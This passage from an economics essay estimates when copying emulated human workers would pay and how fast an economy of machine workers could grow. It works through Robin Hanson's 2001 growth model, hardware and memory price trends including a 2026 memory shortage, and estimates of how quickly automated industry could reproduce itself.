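The table shows the same calculation under other assumptions. The last two rows use Hanson's 10^15 operations per second, which a single H100 can reach in theory with the low-precision arithmetic used in AI programs. Hanson also assumed 10^15 bits of fast memory, or 125 terabytes, which would take about 1,560 H100s.

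| One emulation needs | Hardware price | Yearly cost | Yearly cost divided by yearly output | Halvings of price before copying pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips, at human speed | $600 million | $240 million | about 900 | 10 |
| 20,000 chips, at five times human speed | $600 million | $240 million | about 185 | 7 to 8 |
| 1,560 chips, for Hanson's arithmetic and memory | $47 million | $19 million | about 70 | 6 |
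| 1 chip, for Hanson's arithmetic alone | $30,000 | $12,000 | about 0.05 | none |

In the last row, copying would already be very profitable. Even if the chip ran at only 40 per cent of its capacity, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, the worker would produce almost nine times what the hardware cost. But this row leaves out the cost of memory. With the memory Hanson assumed, the hardware is 1,560 times as expensive and copying does not yet pay. His 1994 figures are often quoted because they require so little arithmetic, but they imply cheap emulated workers only after about twelve more years of falling prices.

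If prices halve every two years, ten halvings take 20 years. That would be 2046, close to Schons's earliest date for a human emulation. Erdil and Besiroglu report a slower rate of one halving every two and a half years. At that rate, the hardware loses value more slowly, so the yearly cost today is lower, at about 760 times the worker's output, but prices take about 24 years to fall far enough.

Both dates depend on memory getting cheaper as quickly as arithmetic, and it may not. Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading machine of 2004, had 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan, twenty years later, has 540 times as much, but it does arithmetic about 42,400 times as fast. If the two machines cost roughly the same, memory per dollar doubled about every 2.2 years, while arithmetic per dollar doubled about every 1.3 years. On the other hand, AI companies buy chips for their arithmetic as well as their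 memory. An emulation that needed little arithmetic could run on a different, perhaps much cheaper, machine.

The first profitable copies would be of exceptionally productive workers. Someone who adds ten times as much to output as the average worker would be worth copying more than three halvings of the hardware price earlier, or about six years. As hardware became cheaper, firms would copy less exceptional people, and the extra workers would lower the marginal product of everyone in the same trade. With the production function used so far and a fixed stock of machines, the workforce has to become 5.7 times as large to halve the marginal product of labour. Each halving of the hardware price after copying became profitable would therefore justify expanding the workforce by that factor, if factories could supply the chips.

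Chips would tightly limit the number of emulated workers at first. The forum post uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equal to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. If all of them ran emulations, they could hold 2,000 workers. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of 100 million simulated workers on the world's hardware is 50,000 times higher, mostly because it assumes that one brain needs much less hardware.

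Copying would also begin to pay well before it produced fast growth. In the previous section's model, growth of 28 to 43 per cent a year required emulations at about $10,000 each. Since each set of hardware does the work of 2.4 people, that is about $24,000 a set, between 14 and 15 halvings below today's $600 million. If the price halved every two years, it would reach that level nine years after the average worker first became worth copying. This delay would matter less if the human economy were rich enough to buy emulations in large numbers, but it makes it unlikely that growth would jump as soon as someone could profit from a copy.

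### Whether designed AI would take the jobs first

All of this matters only if AI that people program directly hasn't already taken the jobs when emulations arrive. Hanson argues that it might not have, because the brain is one of the most complex systems known and is hard to understand. He suggested in 1994 that designing a human-level mind could be among the hardest design tasks people ever face. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so they might have the brain's capacity long before anyone knew how to program human intelligence into them, and emulation would not require that knowledge.

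The weak point in this argument is the assumption that people have to understand intelligence before they can build it. Engineers train today's AI models on very large amounts of text and other data, and the models develop skills that the engineers only partly understand. Training is therefore another way around the problem, and so far it has gone much faster than emulation. Companies in 2026 sell AI models that write reports and computer programs, while the emulation of the worm with 300 neurons remains unfinished after forty years.

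AI also has far more people and money behind it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Basic neuroscience has received about $0.5 billion a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. The forum post's author expects AI to match people at most intellectual work within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, which would be before any human emulation. Others expect this later, but even on Schons's optimistic schedule, AI would have to stall for two decades or more for emulation to arrive first.

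Advanced AI might not speed up emulation enough to close the gap. AI already does much of the work of tracing neurons and could take over the rest. One program Google Research released in 2025 reportedly cut the human correction needed by a factor of about 80. But Schons doubts that the whole project would speed up as much, because much of the work is physical. Brain tissue has to soak, set and swell, and chemistry determines how long that takes. The forum post estimates that even with superhuman AI and unlimited funds, a first human emulation would take at least six months and more likely over a year. That delay would give AI a head start in every job it could do.

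Price would then become the main problem. At 8 to 16 chips for each running copy of a leading AI model, the 20,000 chips for one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 AI workers. The comparison is rough, since a running copy of an AI model does not yet do everything an employee does, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of a thousand for the emulation to compete on price. The brain also does many things an employer has no use for, such as controlling breathing and digestion, and a faithful emulation would need computing power for many of them.

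Hanson's order could still be right in a few circumstances. AI progress might stop short of the skills that make people worth employing, or governments might halt advanced AI and allow emulation to continue. The forum post puts the chance that such a halt happens and emulations are also useful at about 1 per cent, but this is only a guess. Some customers might also insist on a human mind, as people now do with judges or therapists, and pay more for one.

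If AI does arrive first, the condition for copying becomes harder to meet, because a worker's marginal product depends on what else could do the job. Suppose an AI model could do a person's work on one chip for $12,000 a year. An emulation's work would then be worth at most $12,000 a year to a firm, instead of $260,000, because the firm could use the AI model. The emulation's hardware would have to fall from $600 million to about $30,000 before copying paid, which takes 14 halvings instead of ten, and the AI model would be getting cheaper during that time.

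## Hanson's 2001 model and its doubling times

The growth models described so far hold the price of a copied worker constant. But computers have been getting cheaper for decades, so an economy whose workers ran on them could buy more workers for the same money every year. Hanson built his formal model around this fall in price. In September 1998 he told the Extropians mailing list about a draft, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, which covered "uploads or AIs" and found that growth rates could easily rise tenfold or more. In the finished paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), an economy that doubles every 16 years starts doubling every 18 months once machines can do people's jobs cheaply enough.

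In the paper, such machines can be either emulations or software and robots that engineers design. The equations are the same for both, so "machine worker" here means either.

### What goes into the model

Hanson's production function resembles the ones used earlier but has a separate place for computers:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^a × *K*^b × *M*^c

*M* is the stock of ordinary computers, which help people work but cannot replace them. *K* is all other capital, and Hanson includes education and training in it. *L* is labour, which is the number of human workers *H* plus the number of machine workers *U*. The economy can consume its output or invest it:

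*Y* = consumption + new *K* + *P* × (new *M* + new *U*)

Firms buy ordinary computers and machine workers at the same hardware price *P*, which falls at a steady rate whatever happens elsewhere in the economy. The price of other capital stays constant. Hanson ignores wear, lets firms use new capital immediately, and assumes that investors demand a constant interest rate while growth is steady.

Hanson's exponents sum to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71 per cent. He chose a sum below one partly to be conservative and partly because the model otherwise has no steady growth rate.

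### Deriving the growth rate

Let *g* be the growth rate of output, *x* that of technology and *n* that of the human population, and let *d* be the rate at which the hardware price falls. With computers as a third input, the earlier growth formula becomes

*g* = *x* + *a* × (growth of *L*) + *b* × (growth of *K*) + *c* × (growth of *M*)

Investors' required returns determine how fast *K* and *M* grow. A dollar of ordinary capital has to earn the interest rate. Its marginal product is *b* × *Y* / *K*, so *Y* / *K* has to stay constant, which means *K* grows at the same rate as output, *g*.

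A computer has to earn more, by the condition that the previous section gave for making a copy:

*c* × *Y* / *M* = (interest rate + *d*) × *P*

The interest rate and *d* are constant, so the right side falls at rate *d*. The left side falls equally fast only if the stock of computers, *M*, grows at *g* + *d*, which is *d* faster than output. If output grows at 4 per cent a year and hardware prices fall at 35 per cent a year, firms expand their stock of computers at 39 per cent a year.

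While hardware is expensive, a machine worker would earn less than it cost, and nobody builds one. Labour then grows only as fast as the human population:

*g* = *x* + *a* × *n* + *b* × *g* + *c* × (*g* + *d*)

Collecting the terms in *g* on one side gives the growth rate before machine workers:

*g* = (*x* + *a* × *n* + *c* × *d*) / (1 − *b* − *c*)

Once hardware is cheap enough, firms build machine workers until one more of them adds as much to output as one more ordinary computer. When machine workers far outnumber people, labour grows as fast as the stock of computers, at *g* + *d*:

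*g* = *x* + *b* × *g* + (*a* + *c*) × (*g* + *d*)

The growth rate after machine workers is then

*g* = (*x* + (*a* + *c*) × *d*) / (1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

Human population growth no longer appears in the formula, and the falling hardware price now affects growth through labour as well as ordinary computers. The denominator is also smaller, because investors can now use extra output to buy more labour, which produces more output to invest.

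Neither formula contains a saving rate. With exponents that sum to less than one, higher saving makes the economy larger but does not change its steady growth rate. Depreciation would not change the growth rate either, since it only adds a constant to the return required on each machine.

### From 16 years to 18 months

Hanson set *a* at 0.25, *b* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.02. The human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year and technology by 1 per cent, and the hardware price halves every two years, which makes *d* 34.7 per cent (0.693 / 2). Before machine workers, growth in per cent is

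(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.52) = 2.07 / 0.48 = 4.3

and output doubles every 16 years. Once machine workers do most jobs, it is

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.77) = 10.36 / 0.23 = 45

which means a doubling every 18 months. Hanson defended so unfamiliar a number partly by pointing to past changes in growth rates.

The number of machine workers grows even faster, at *g* + *d*, or about 80 per cent. It becomes 2.2 times as large each year while output becomes 1.6 times as large, so output per worker falls, and wages fall with it.

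Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth rises to roughly the rate at which computing improves. This holds for these numbers because the formula multiplies *d* by 0.27 / 0.23, which is close to one. With exponents a fifth larger, the multiplier would be more than four.

Hanson's labour exponent is 0.25, although wages take about two-thirds of income in rich countries, because he counts only untrained labour as labour and puts education and training in *K*. Firms in his model must therefore pay to train every machine worker, at a price that never falls. This does not suit emulations, because a copy already has the skills of the original.

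If half of *K*'s exponent, or 0.25, represents training, then labour and training together have an exponent of 0.5. This is about two-thirds of the total of 0.77, close to the wage share. If copying a worker also copies the training, the growth rate becomes (1 + 0.52 × 34.7) / 0.23, or about 83 per cent, and output doubles every 10 months. Hanson's doubling time of 18 months is then too long for emulations, provided that the hardware price halves every two years.

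### Larger exponents and jobs kept for people

Hanson also tried exponents a fifth larger (0.3, 0.6 and 0.024). These would make the economy grow too fast before machine workers arrive, so he lowered the growth of technology from 1 per cent to about 0.34 per cent to match the past. Growth with machine workers is then 152 per cent, and output doubles in under six months. Both versions fit the past equally well, so we cannot use past growth to tell which is right.

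Some customers might pay extra to have a person do a job, perhaps for status. Hanson models this by leaving human labour an exponent of 0.05, a fifth of its original 0.25, and giving machines the rest. This lowers growth from 45 to 31 per cent a year and lengthens the doubling time from 18 to 27 months. If people kept half of labour's exponent, output would double every four years. Even if they kept four-fifths, growth would be about 9 per cent, twice the rate before machine workers.

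### Automating one job at a time

In the basic model, machines suddenly become able to do every job. Hanson's second model has a continuous range of jobs, ordered by how much better people are at them than computers. Firms give computers the jobs where the human advantage is smallest. As hardware gets cheaper, firms give computers jobs further up the range, and people crowd into the jobs that remain.

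In one of Hanson's examples, the human advantage is three times as large at the job 75 per cent of the way along the range as at the job 25 per cent along. He finds that machines could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years if hardware prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year.

Machines have to offset a threefold rise in the human advantage and a threefold fall in the share of jobs left to people, which makes human labour relatively cheaper. Together, these amount to a factor of nine. Machines make up this difference in four years, as hardware becomes four times as cheap and output per person rises by a factor of about 2.25, which makes people more expensive to hire (4 × 2.25 = 9).

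Hanson assumed the 22 per cent growth, but we can check whether his model produces it. His growth equation has two terms that the simpler formula lacks. One speeds growth up as machines take over jobs, and the other slows it down as they move into jobs where people have a larger advantage. The slowing term appears to be an algebraic error. It cancels when we rederive the equation from his definitions, because a firm is indifferent between a person and a machine at the border between human and machine jobs, so moving that border slightly doesn't change output.

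The table uses the corrected equation with Hanson's original numbers, and assumes that the human advantage rises at an even rate along the range.

| Jobs that machines do | Growth rate if the border stops there | Growth rate while it moves |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 8 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 16 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 27 per cent | 38 per cent |

The whole transition takes a little under four years, so Hanson's example is consistent with his model. If the slowing term were left in, growth at the halfway point would be only about 8 per cent. The calculation still holds the interest rate constant, but investors would probably demand more interest as growth rose, which would slow the transition somewhat.

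Hanson's third model separates hardware from software and assumes that software costs as much as ordinary capital. He reports that his results still hold, but while the equation keeps its form, the growth rate may be lower. If half of a machine worker's contribution came from software that firms had to buy again for each worker, only the other half would benefit from falling hardware prices. Growth would be about 25 per cent a year, and output would double every 34 months. This matters less for emulations, because their software is the brain model, which a firm can copy at almost no cost.

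### Learning by doing

Hanson's basic model simply assumes that technology improves and hardware gets cheaper. In a further variant, both happen because people gain experience. Technology rises with the economy's cumulative output raised to the power 0.23. The price of hardware is inversely proportional to cumulative computer production raised to the power 0.89, so each doubling of that production total cuts the price by 46 per cent.

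In steady growth, technology then grows at 0.23 × *g*. The price falls at 0.89 times the growth rate of computers, and since computers grow at *g* + *d*, they must grow at *g* / (1 − 0.89), about nine times as fast as output. Putting both into the earlier formula gives

*g* = (*a* × *n*) / (1 − *b* − 0.23 − *c* / 0.11)

where *a* is now the exponent on jobs that people do and *c* the exponent on jobs that computers do. With 0.25 and 0.02, the denominator is 0.088, and output doubles every 16 years as before. Hanson then moves just 0.009 from people to computers. The denominator falls to 0.006, and the paper gives a doubling time of 13 months. The rounded inputs that it prints give nearly 15 months, but unrounded values that exactly match the earlier growth rates do give 13. The same small change in the basic model shortens the doubling time only from 16 to 14 years.

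If the human exponent falls a little further, to 0.24, the denominator becomes negative, so there is no steady growth rate and growth keeps accelerating.

The 13-month doubling time deserves little weight because it describes an economy that has automated less than 4 per cent of its labour but already grows about 15 times as fast as before. The result depends on assuming that experience caused the whole fall in hardware prices. If some of the fall came from science that would have advanced anyway, more production would cut prices by less, and the denominator would be further from zero. Hanson himself dropped this variant and returned to the basic model to keep his estimates conservative.

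### How much depends on falling hardware prices

If the hardware price stayed constant, *d* would be zero, and the formulas would give growth of 2.9 per cent before machine workers (1.375 / 0.48) and 4.3 per cent after (1 / 0.23). Copying workers would then shorten the doubling time from 24 years to 16, still far longer than the 18 months in Hanson's result. About nine-tenths of Hanson's 45 per cent growth therefore comes from cheaper hardware. If the price halved every three years instead of every two, growth with machine workers would be 31 per cent and output would double every 26 months.

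His assumption has held up well for arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 per cent more performance each year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 per cent. That rate doubles performance every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips. These figures use the chips' peak specifications, which real programs seldom reach.

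*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds that the price of arithmetic on 16-bit numbers falls by 30 per cent a year, halving about every two years. The estimate uses Epoch AI's hardware data, so it is not independent confirmation. Arithmetic at the lowest precision each chip supports gets cheaper faster, by 41 per cent a year. But chip makers cannot keep lowering precision forever, and an emulation may need more precision than an AI model does.

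Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic, and an emulation needs about nine times as many chips for memory as for arithmetic (see the previous section). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers chips that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. Each year, a dollar bought 41 per cent more 16-bit arithmetic but only 9 per cent more memory. Among the best chips of each year, the gain in memory was about 6 per cent. At 9 per cent, the price of memory halves every eight years.

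The table puts these trends into Hanson's formula and leaves his other numbers unchanged.

| Hardware price | Price halves every | Growth with machine workers | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | never | 4.3 per cent | 16 years |
| Memory, from Del Sozzo and colleagues | 8 years | 14 per cent | 4.8 years |
| Illustration | 3 years | 31 per cent | 26 months |
| Hanson's assumption | 2 years | 45 per cent | 18 months |
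| Arithmetic, from Epoch AI | 1.7 years | 51 per cent | 16 months |
| Lowest-precision arithmetic, from *To Store or To Regenerate?* | 1.3 years | 66 per cent | 13 months |

The memory row probably overstates the doubling time somewhat. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation, and a correction of about 2.5 per cent a year would shorten the doubling time to four years. Their prices are also for whole chips, which became more expensive largely because they did more arithmetic, whereas an emulation's owner might buy machines with more memory and less arithmetic capacity. The previous section's rough comparison of two supercomputers suggested that memory per dollar doubled every 2.2 years. The doubling time for emulations could therefore be anywhere from under two years to about five.

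### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory prices have recently risen instead of falling. AI companies want more memory than manufacturers can supply, partly because how fast a chip can read its memory often limits how fast it can run an AI model, as Epoch AI notes. In January, the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional memory chips (DRAM) would rise by 55 to 60 per cent in the first quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026).

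According to Counterpoint figures reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, worldwide DRAM revenue by the third quarter was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, while shipments had risen by only about 4 per cent. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high, although some of that increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory. At Hanson's rate of one halving every two years, that rise would cancel more than four years of progress.

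The shortage also looks unlikely to end soon. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected contract prices to rise another 10 to 15 per cent in the last quarter of the year. Industry sources cited in Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30 to 50 per cent less over the following two to three quarters. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and flash memory will take 68 per cent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, up from 47 per cent in 2026.

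The rent for an H100, the chip used in the previous section's estimates, also rose, from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August, according to UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. At $3, the 20,000 chips for one emulation would cost about $526 million a year to rent, instead of $350 million. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a smaller rise for the H100, 35 per cent since January, but 160 per cent for the newer H200. Its figures come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies.

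One bad year would mainly delay the date when copying becomes profitable, without changing a steady growth rate that depends on decades of falling prices. In November, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still showed an estimate of 49 per cent a year, but the underlying data stop at the end of 2025.

The shortage casts doubt on Hanson's assumption that prices fall at the same rate however much hardware firms buy. His fast-growing economy needs 2.2 times as much hardware each year as the year before. Chip makers have recently matched that pace. Epoch AI reports that quarterly sales of AI computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The price of arithmetic kept falling through 2025, but then memory makers fell behind and prices rose sharply. An emulation economy would have to expand production of every component this quickly for much longer.

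### When the exponents add up to nearly one

Hanson thought he had probably underestimated growth, partly because economists often assume exponents that sum to one or more. The formula's denominator is one minus the sum of the exponents, so growth increases without limit as the sum approaches one.

Across the table, all three exponents rise in proportion and technology growth falls, as in Hanson's calculations, so that growth before machine workers stays at 4.3 per cent. In all cases, the hardware price halves every two years.

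| Sum of exponents | Growth with machine workers | Doubling time | Share of output invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 45 per cent | 18 months | 74 per cent |
| 0.85 | 73 per cent | 11 months | 83 per cent |
| 0.90 | 114 per cent | 7 months | 89 per cent |
| 0.95 | 235 per cent | 3.5 months | 94 per cent |
| 0.99 | 1,209 per cent | 3 weeks | 99 per cent |

The last column shows the share of output the economy would have to invest to keep growing at that rate. It assumes that investors demand an interest rate two percentage points above the growth rate, which follows from one of the simple descriptions of saving that Hanson mentions. Before machine workers, the same calculation gives 36 per cent, including spending on education. A doubling time of three weeks would require people to invest nearly all their output. Even at much slower growth rates, growth would depend on how much people were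 willing to save.

If the exponents sum to one, the formula divides by zero and no longer applies. Growth then depends on the saving rate and the price of a worker. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, a saving rate of 20 per cent and a price of $15,000 per worker give 30 per cent growth without any fall in hardware prices.

This is consistent with the 4.3 per cent that Hanson's formula gives for a constant price, because the formula describes only the steady rate that an economy eventually reaches, which may take a long time. In the earlier example with emulations at $10,000 each, the exponents summed to one and wealth grew by 43 per cent a year indefinitely. If they summed to 0.95, growth would slow to 38 per cent by the time wealth had multiplied tenfold and to 29 per cent after a thousandfold increase. With Hanson's 0.77, it would slow to 23 per cent and 5 per cent at the same points.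 Even so, wealth would multiply tenfold in about seven years, without technological progress or a further fall in the price of an emulation.

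## How fast factories could reproduce themselves

In Hanson's 2001 formula, cheaper computers produce most of the growth. But an economy also needs steel, electricity and machine tools, and the plants that make them have to be built rather than copied. Even if workers cost nothing, output could grow only as fast as factories, mines and power plants could make more of themselves. This maximum pace is called the self-reproduction rate, or the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, whose paper on the theory appeared in English in 1945. An economy grows at this rate when it consumes nothing and puts all its output into new equipment, with each kind made in the right proportion.

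The earlier estimate of nearly three years is for copying an economy's whole capital stock. An economy devoted only to growth can grow faster than that estimate suggests, because it would not copy its houses, shops and hotels.

### An economy of steel and machines

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and its workers cost nothing. Each year, a machine can either produce 10 tonnes of steel or build two new machines, each of which requires 10 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

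With 300 machines, the best plan is for 200 to make steel and 100 to build machines. The steelmaking machines produce 2,000 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the 200 new machines that the others can build. Thirty machines wear out each year, so the stock is growing by 170 machines, or 57 per cent, a year. If the economy keeps the same proportions, it doubles every 15 months.

Any other split is slower. If 250 machines make steel and 50 build machines, the economy has steel to spare but gains only 100 new machines, and growth falls to 23 per cent. Growth also falls to 23 per cent if 100 make steel and 200 build machines, because the builders run out of steel.

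If every machine ran twice as many hours without wearing out faster, the economy would build 400 machines a year and lose 30, raising its growth from 57 to 123 per cent a year. If instead each new machine took six months to ship and install, growth would fall to 44 per cent, because the machines starting work today would have been built six months ago, when the economy was smaller.

An economy with many goods follows the same rule. For each good,

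output = amount used up in making other goods + replacements for worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment in use

For machines in the example, the equation is 200 = 0 + 30 + 0.57 × 300. The self-reproduction rate is the highest growth rate at which the equation holds for every good at once.

### The rate for American industry

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, applies this rule to the United States. A researcher at Coefficient Giving who posts as djbinder wrote both the series and the forum post estimating that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips. The calculation uses the government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries bought from the others, and data on how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out. It assumes that machines do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay the same.

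The table gives the rates from djbinder's May 2026 revision, which uses higher costs for robots and computing than the earlier version. Doubling times are in brackets.

| How hard plants run | Free labour | Robots and computers at expected cost | Robots and computers at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 61 per cent (14 months) | 56 per cent (15 months) | 33 per cent (25 months) |
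| Full capacity in existing shifts | 77 per cent (11 months) | 72 per cent (12 months) | 42 per cent (20 months) |
| Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 85 per cent (10 months) | 79 per cent (10 to 11 months) | 46 per cent (18 months) |
| Every hour of the year, with no stops | 138 per cent (6 months) | 126 per cent (7 months) | 69 per cent (12 months) |

Running hours make a large difference because most plants stand idle at night. The third row uses a Census Bureau survey in which firms estimate how much they could produce in a national emergency. djbinder thinks an automated economy would probably fall between the last two rows, because robots could change tools faster than people but furnaces would still need to cool.

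The free-labour column also shows the fastest that factories could reproduce themselves with emulated workers and present methods, because labour cannot cost less than nothing. The earlier two-input model gave almost the same limit, a doubling about every ten months, if people saved everything and firms could not easily replace machines with workers. That calculation was much cruder, so the close match is partly luck.

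Paying for labour lowers growth only from 85 to 79 per cent when plants run round the clock. The calculation assumes that a $30,000 robot body works nearly all the time and replaces about four people who each earn $70,000 a year. It also assumes that a $425,000 server, including its share of the building and power supply, does the thinking of about 130 people. Both cost little compared with the plant around them. Humanoid robots cost a few hundred thousand dollars today, so the last column is closer to current robot prices. Even in that column, the economy doubles in about two years or less.

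In an economy growing at this pace, machinery would rise from 1 per cent of output today to 17 per cent, and construction from 5 to about 20 per cent. Robot factories would account for 1.4 per cent of output and data centres for 0.5 per cent.

The result does not depend much on using American data. djbinder ran a similar calculation for 18 rich countries, assuming free labour and using tables of only 45 industries, and excluded Britain and Ireland because their figures were faulty. The rates ranged from 39 per cent in Germany to 68 per cent in France, and the rate for the United States was 54 per cent instead of 61. Coarse tables give lower rates because they combine fast-growing industries with slow ones.

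The assumptions about wear and trade are less certain. If machines wore out in proportion to their use, the rate would fall by about 2.5 percentage points in the third row and 9 in the last. The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy, but American firms import many of their machines and chips. The tables therefore show how a rich trading country buys its equipment, and it might produce that equipment differently if it had to make everything at home.

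### Ore, oil and building time

Miners generally dig the best deposits first, so a larger economy has to use poorer ones, which take more equipment to produce each tonne. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, for example, so doubling the world's stock of equipment would mean mining about as much again as in all of history, some 800 million tonnes. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the ore would then contain about 0.37 per cent copper instead of 0.5 per cent, and that mines would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. For an economy ten times today's size, they would need 3.3 times as much.

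Poorer deposits of all metals would take only about 2 percentage points off the growth rate, because the growing economy uses far more iron than copper and iron ore is plentiful. Aluminium could also replace copper in most wiring.

Oil is a bigger obstacle. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Doubling the stock of capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and multiplying it by five would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than the recoverable supply. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large. There is enough coal for any plausible expansion, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. The AI model Claude helped substantially with the appendices that contain these estimates, so they are less certain than the main results.

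The economy would therefore have to switch to other sources of electricity, which need more equipment. With plants running round the clock and 2030 cost forecasts, growth would be 79 per cent with fossil fuels, 50 per cent with nuclear power alone, and 45 per cent with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The solar figure is probably too high, because four hours of storage would not supply a solar grid through a winter night.

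Building time slows growth just as the installation delay did in the two-good example. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The average delay between using materials and opening the factory is about half the building time, because builders use materials throughout construction. With average delays of six months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment, growth would fall from 79 to 66 per cent. With two years for buildings and six months for equipment, it would fall to 46 per cent.

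The next table adds these costs one after another. It uses an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings.

| Cost added | Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 85 per cent | 138 per cent |
| Robots and computers | 79 per cent | 126 per cent |
| Mines and wells need twice the equipment | 70 per cent | 120 per cent |
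| Construction delays | 59 per cent | 95 per cent |

These last figures give doubling times of 14 and 9 months, from which djbinder concludes that the economy could double in about a year. The third row is meant to cover both poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels, but its growth rate looks too high for that. The same post finds that relying on nuclear or solar power alone would reduce growth to 45 or 50 per cent, well below 70. If construction delays then reduced growth by the same proportion as in the table, it would be about 40 per cent and output would double every 21 months. A mixed grid might do better, since solar panels without batteries give 68 per cent and wind 65 per cent, but it would still need storage and transmission lines. All these rates also assume that people reinvest everything, which they would not.

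### Starting from today's economy

The self-reproduction rate applies only once an economy has the right mix of industries. The United States has a large service sector and few machine builders, so its economy is more like the two-good example with too many machines on one side.

In a simple calculation in Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, investors put a fixed share of today's output each year into a new automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. If the share is 13 per cent, about what Americans now invest in buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If it is 0.1 per cent, doubling takes about twelve years. The difference is only seven years because the new sector's own growth soon outweighs what investors put in.

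djbinder then modelled the change industry by industry, using a table of 71 industries and holding household consumption at today's level. A planner decides at every moment which industries to expand. Machinery and metals double within months, since the economy makes so little of them now and can redirect other industries' inputs to them. Electricity and other utilities are slowest, because they are already a large industry and a power plant needs a lot of equipment for each dollar of output. The table gives the years until their output reaches each multiple of today's.

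| Scenario | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computers at expected cost, plants run as now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Same costs, plants run round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

In the model behind this table, new equipment starts work immediately. With an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years, the first doubling in the last row would take about four years instead of 2.4. If people also saved only half of output, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Converting existing buildings and machines to new uses would shorten this by at most a few months, because most of them are already in use and much of the rest is housing.

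This also limits the early rush to buy copies, because a rich human economy could pay for emulations much faster than it could expand its power plants.

### Methods for an economy with cheap labour

Firms chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. Both conditions would change if machines did all the work. Part 3 of the series calculates how much faster the economy could grow if firms adapted their methods. Its central estimate is a self-reproduction rate of 100 to 200 per cent a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

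The most certain gain comes from dropping whatever serves only human employees, such as offices, canteens, payroll departments and driver's cabs. With that saving and fast construction, the rate is 88 per cent when plants run round the clock. The gains from other changes are harder to measure. Average plants could copy the methods of the best ones, and firms could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor buy in an economy that doubles every year. Firms could also return to methods that use more workers and less equipment. Together, all these changes raise the rate to between 128 and 141 per cent. The upper figure depends on Claude's estimates of how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment, and no measurements support those estimates.

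The self-reproduction rate of American industry has more than halved since 1947, because firms kept replacing workers with machinery. A 1947 steel mill needed many more people for each tonne of steel but tied up less capital. In a separate calculation, Part 3 assumes that 97 of the 398 industries can use the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. Restricting this choice to goods that can be compared in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and leaving out offices, gives a self-reproduction rate of 112 per cent. Including the less comparable goods and the other savings raises it to between 169 and 184 per cent.

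Most of these gains require very cheap labour. In Part 3, robots and computers replace a person for about 8 per cent of the person's wage, so a mill with fifty workers is a better investment than one with five. If an emulation cost as much as a person, the modern five-worker mill would still be cheaper. An emulation economy would gain immediately from dropping offices, but the older methods would only become worthwhile once hardware prices fell. The estimates of four to eight months also leave out the switch from fossil fuels, which had a large effect on the earlier results.

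### Forethought's estimate of a year

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, reached a similar figure with shorter calculations. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by its own description, compares the value that American factories add in a year, about $2.6 trillion in 2022, with the value of their buildings and equipment, about $5.4 trillion. If factories produced only more factories, this stock would double in about two years. The paper shortens the estimate to roughly one year or less, because automated plants could run day and night and AI managers might make them two to four times as productive.

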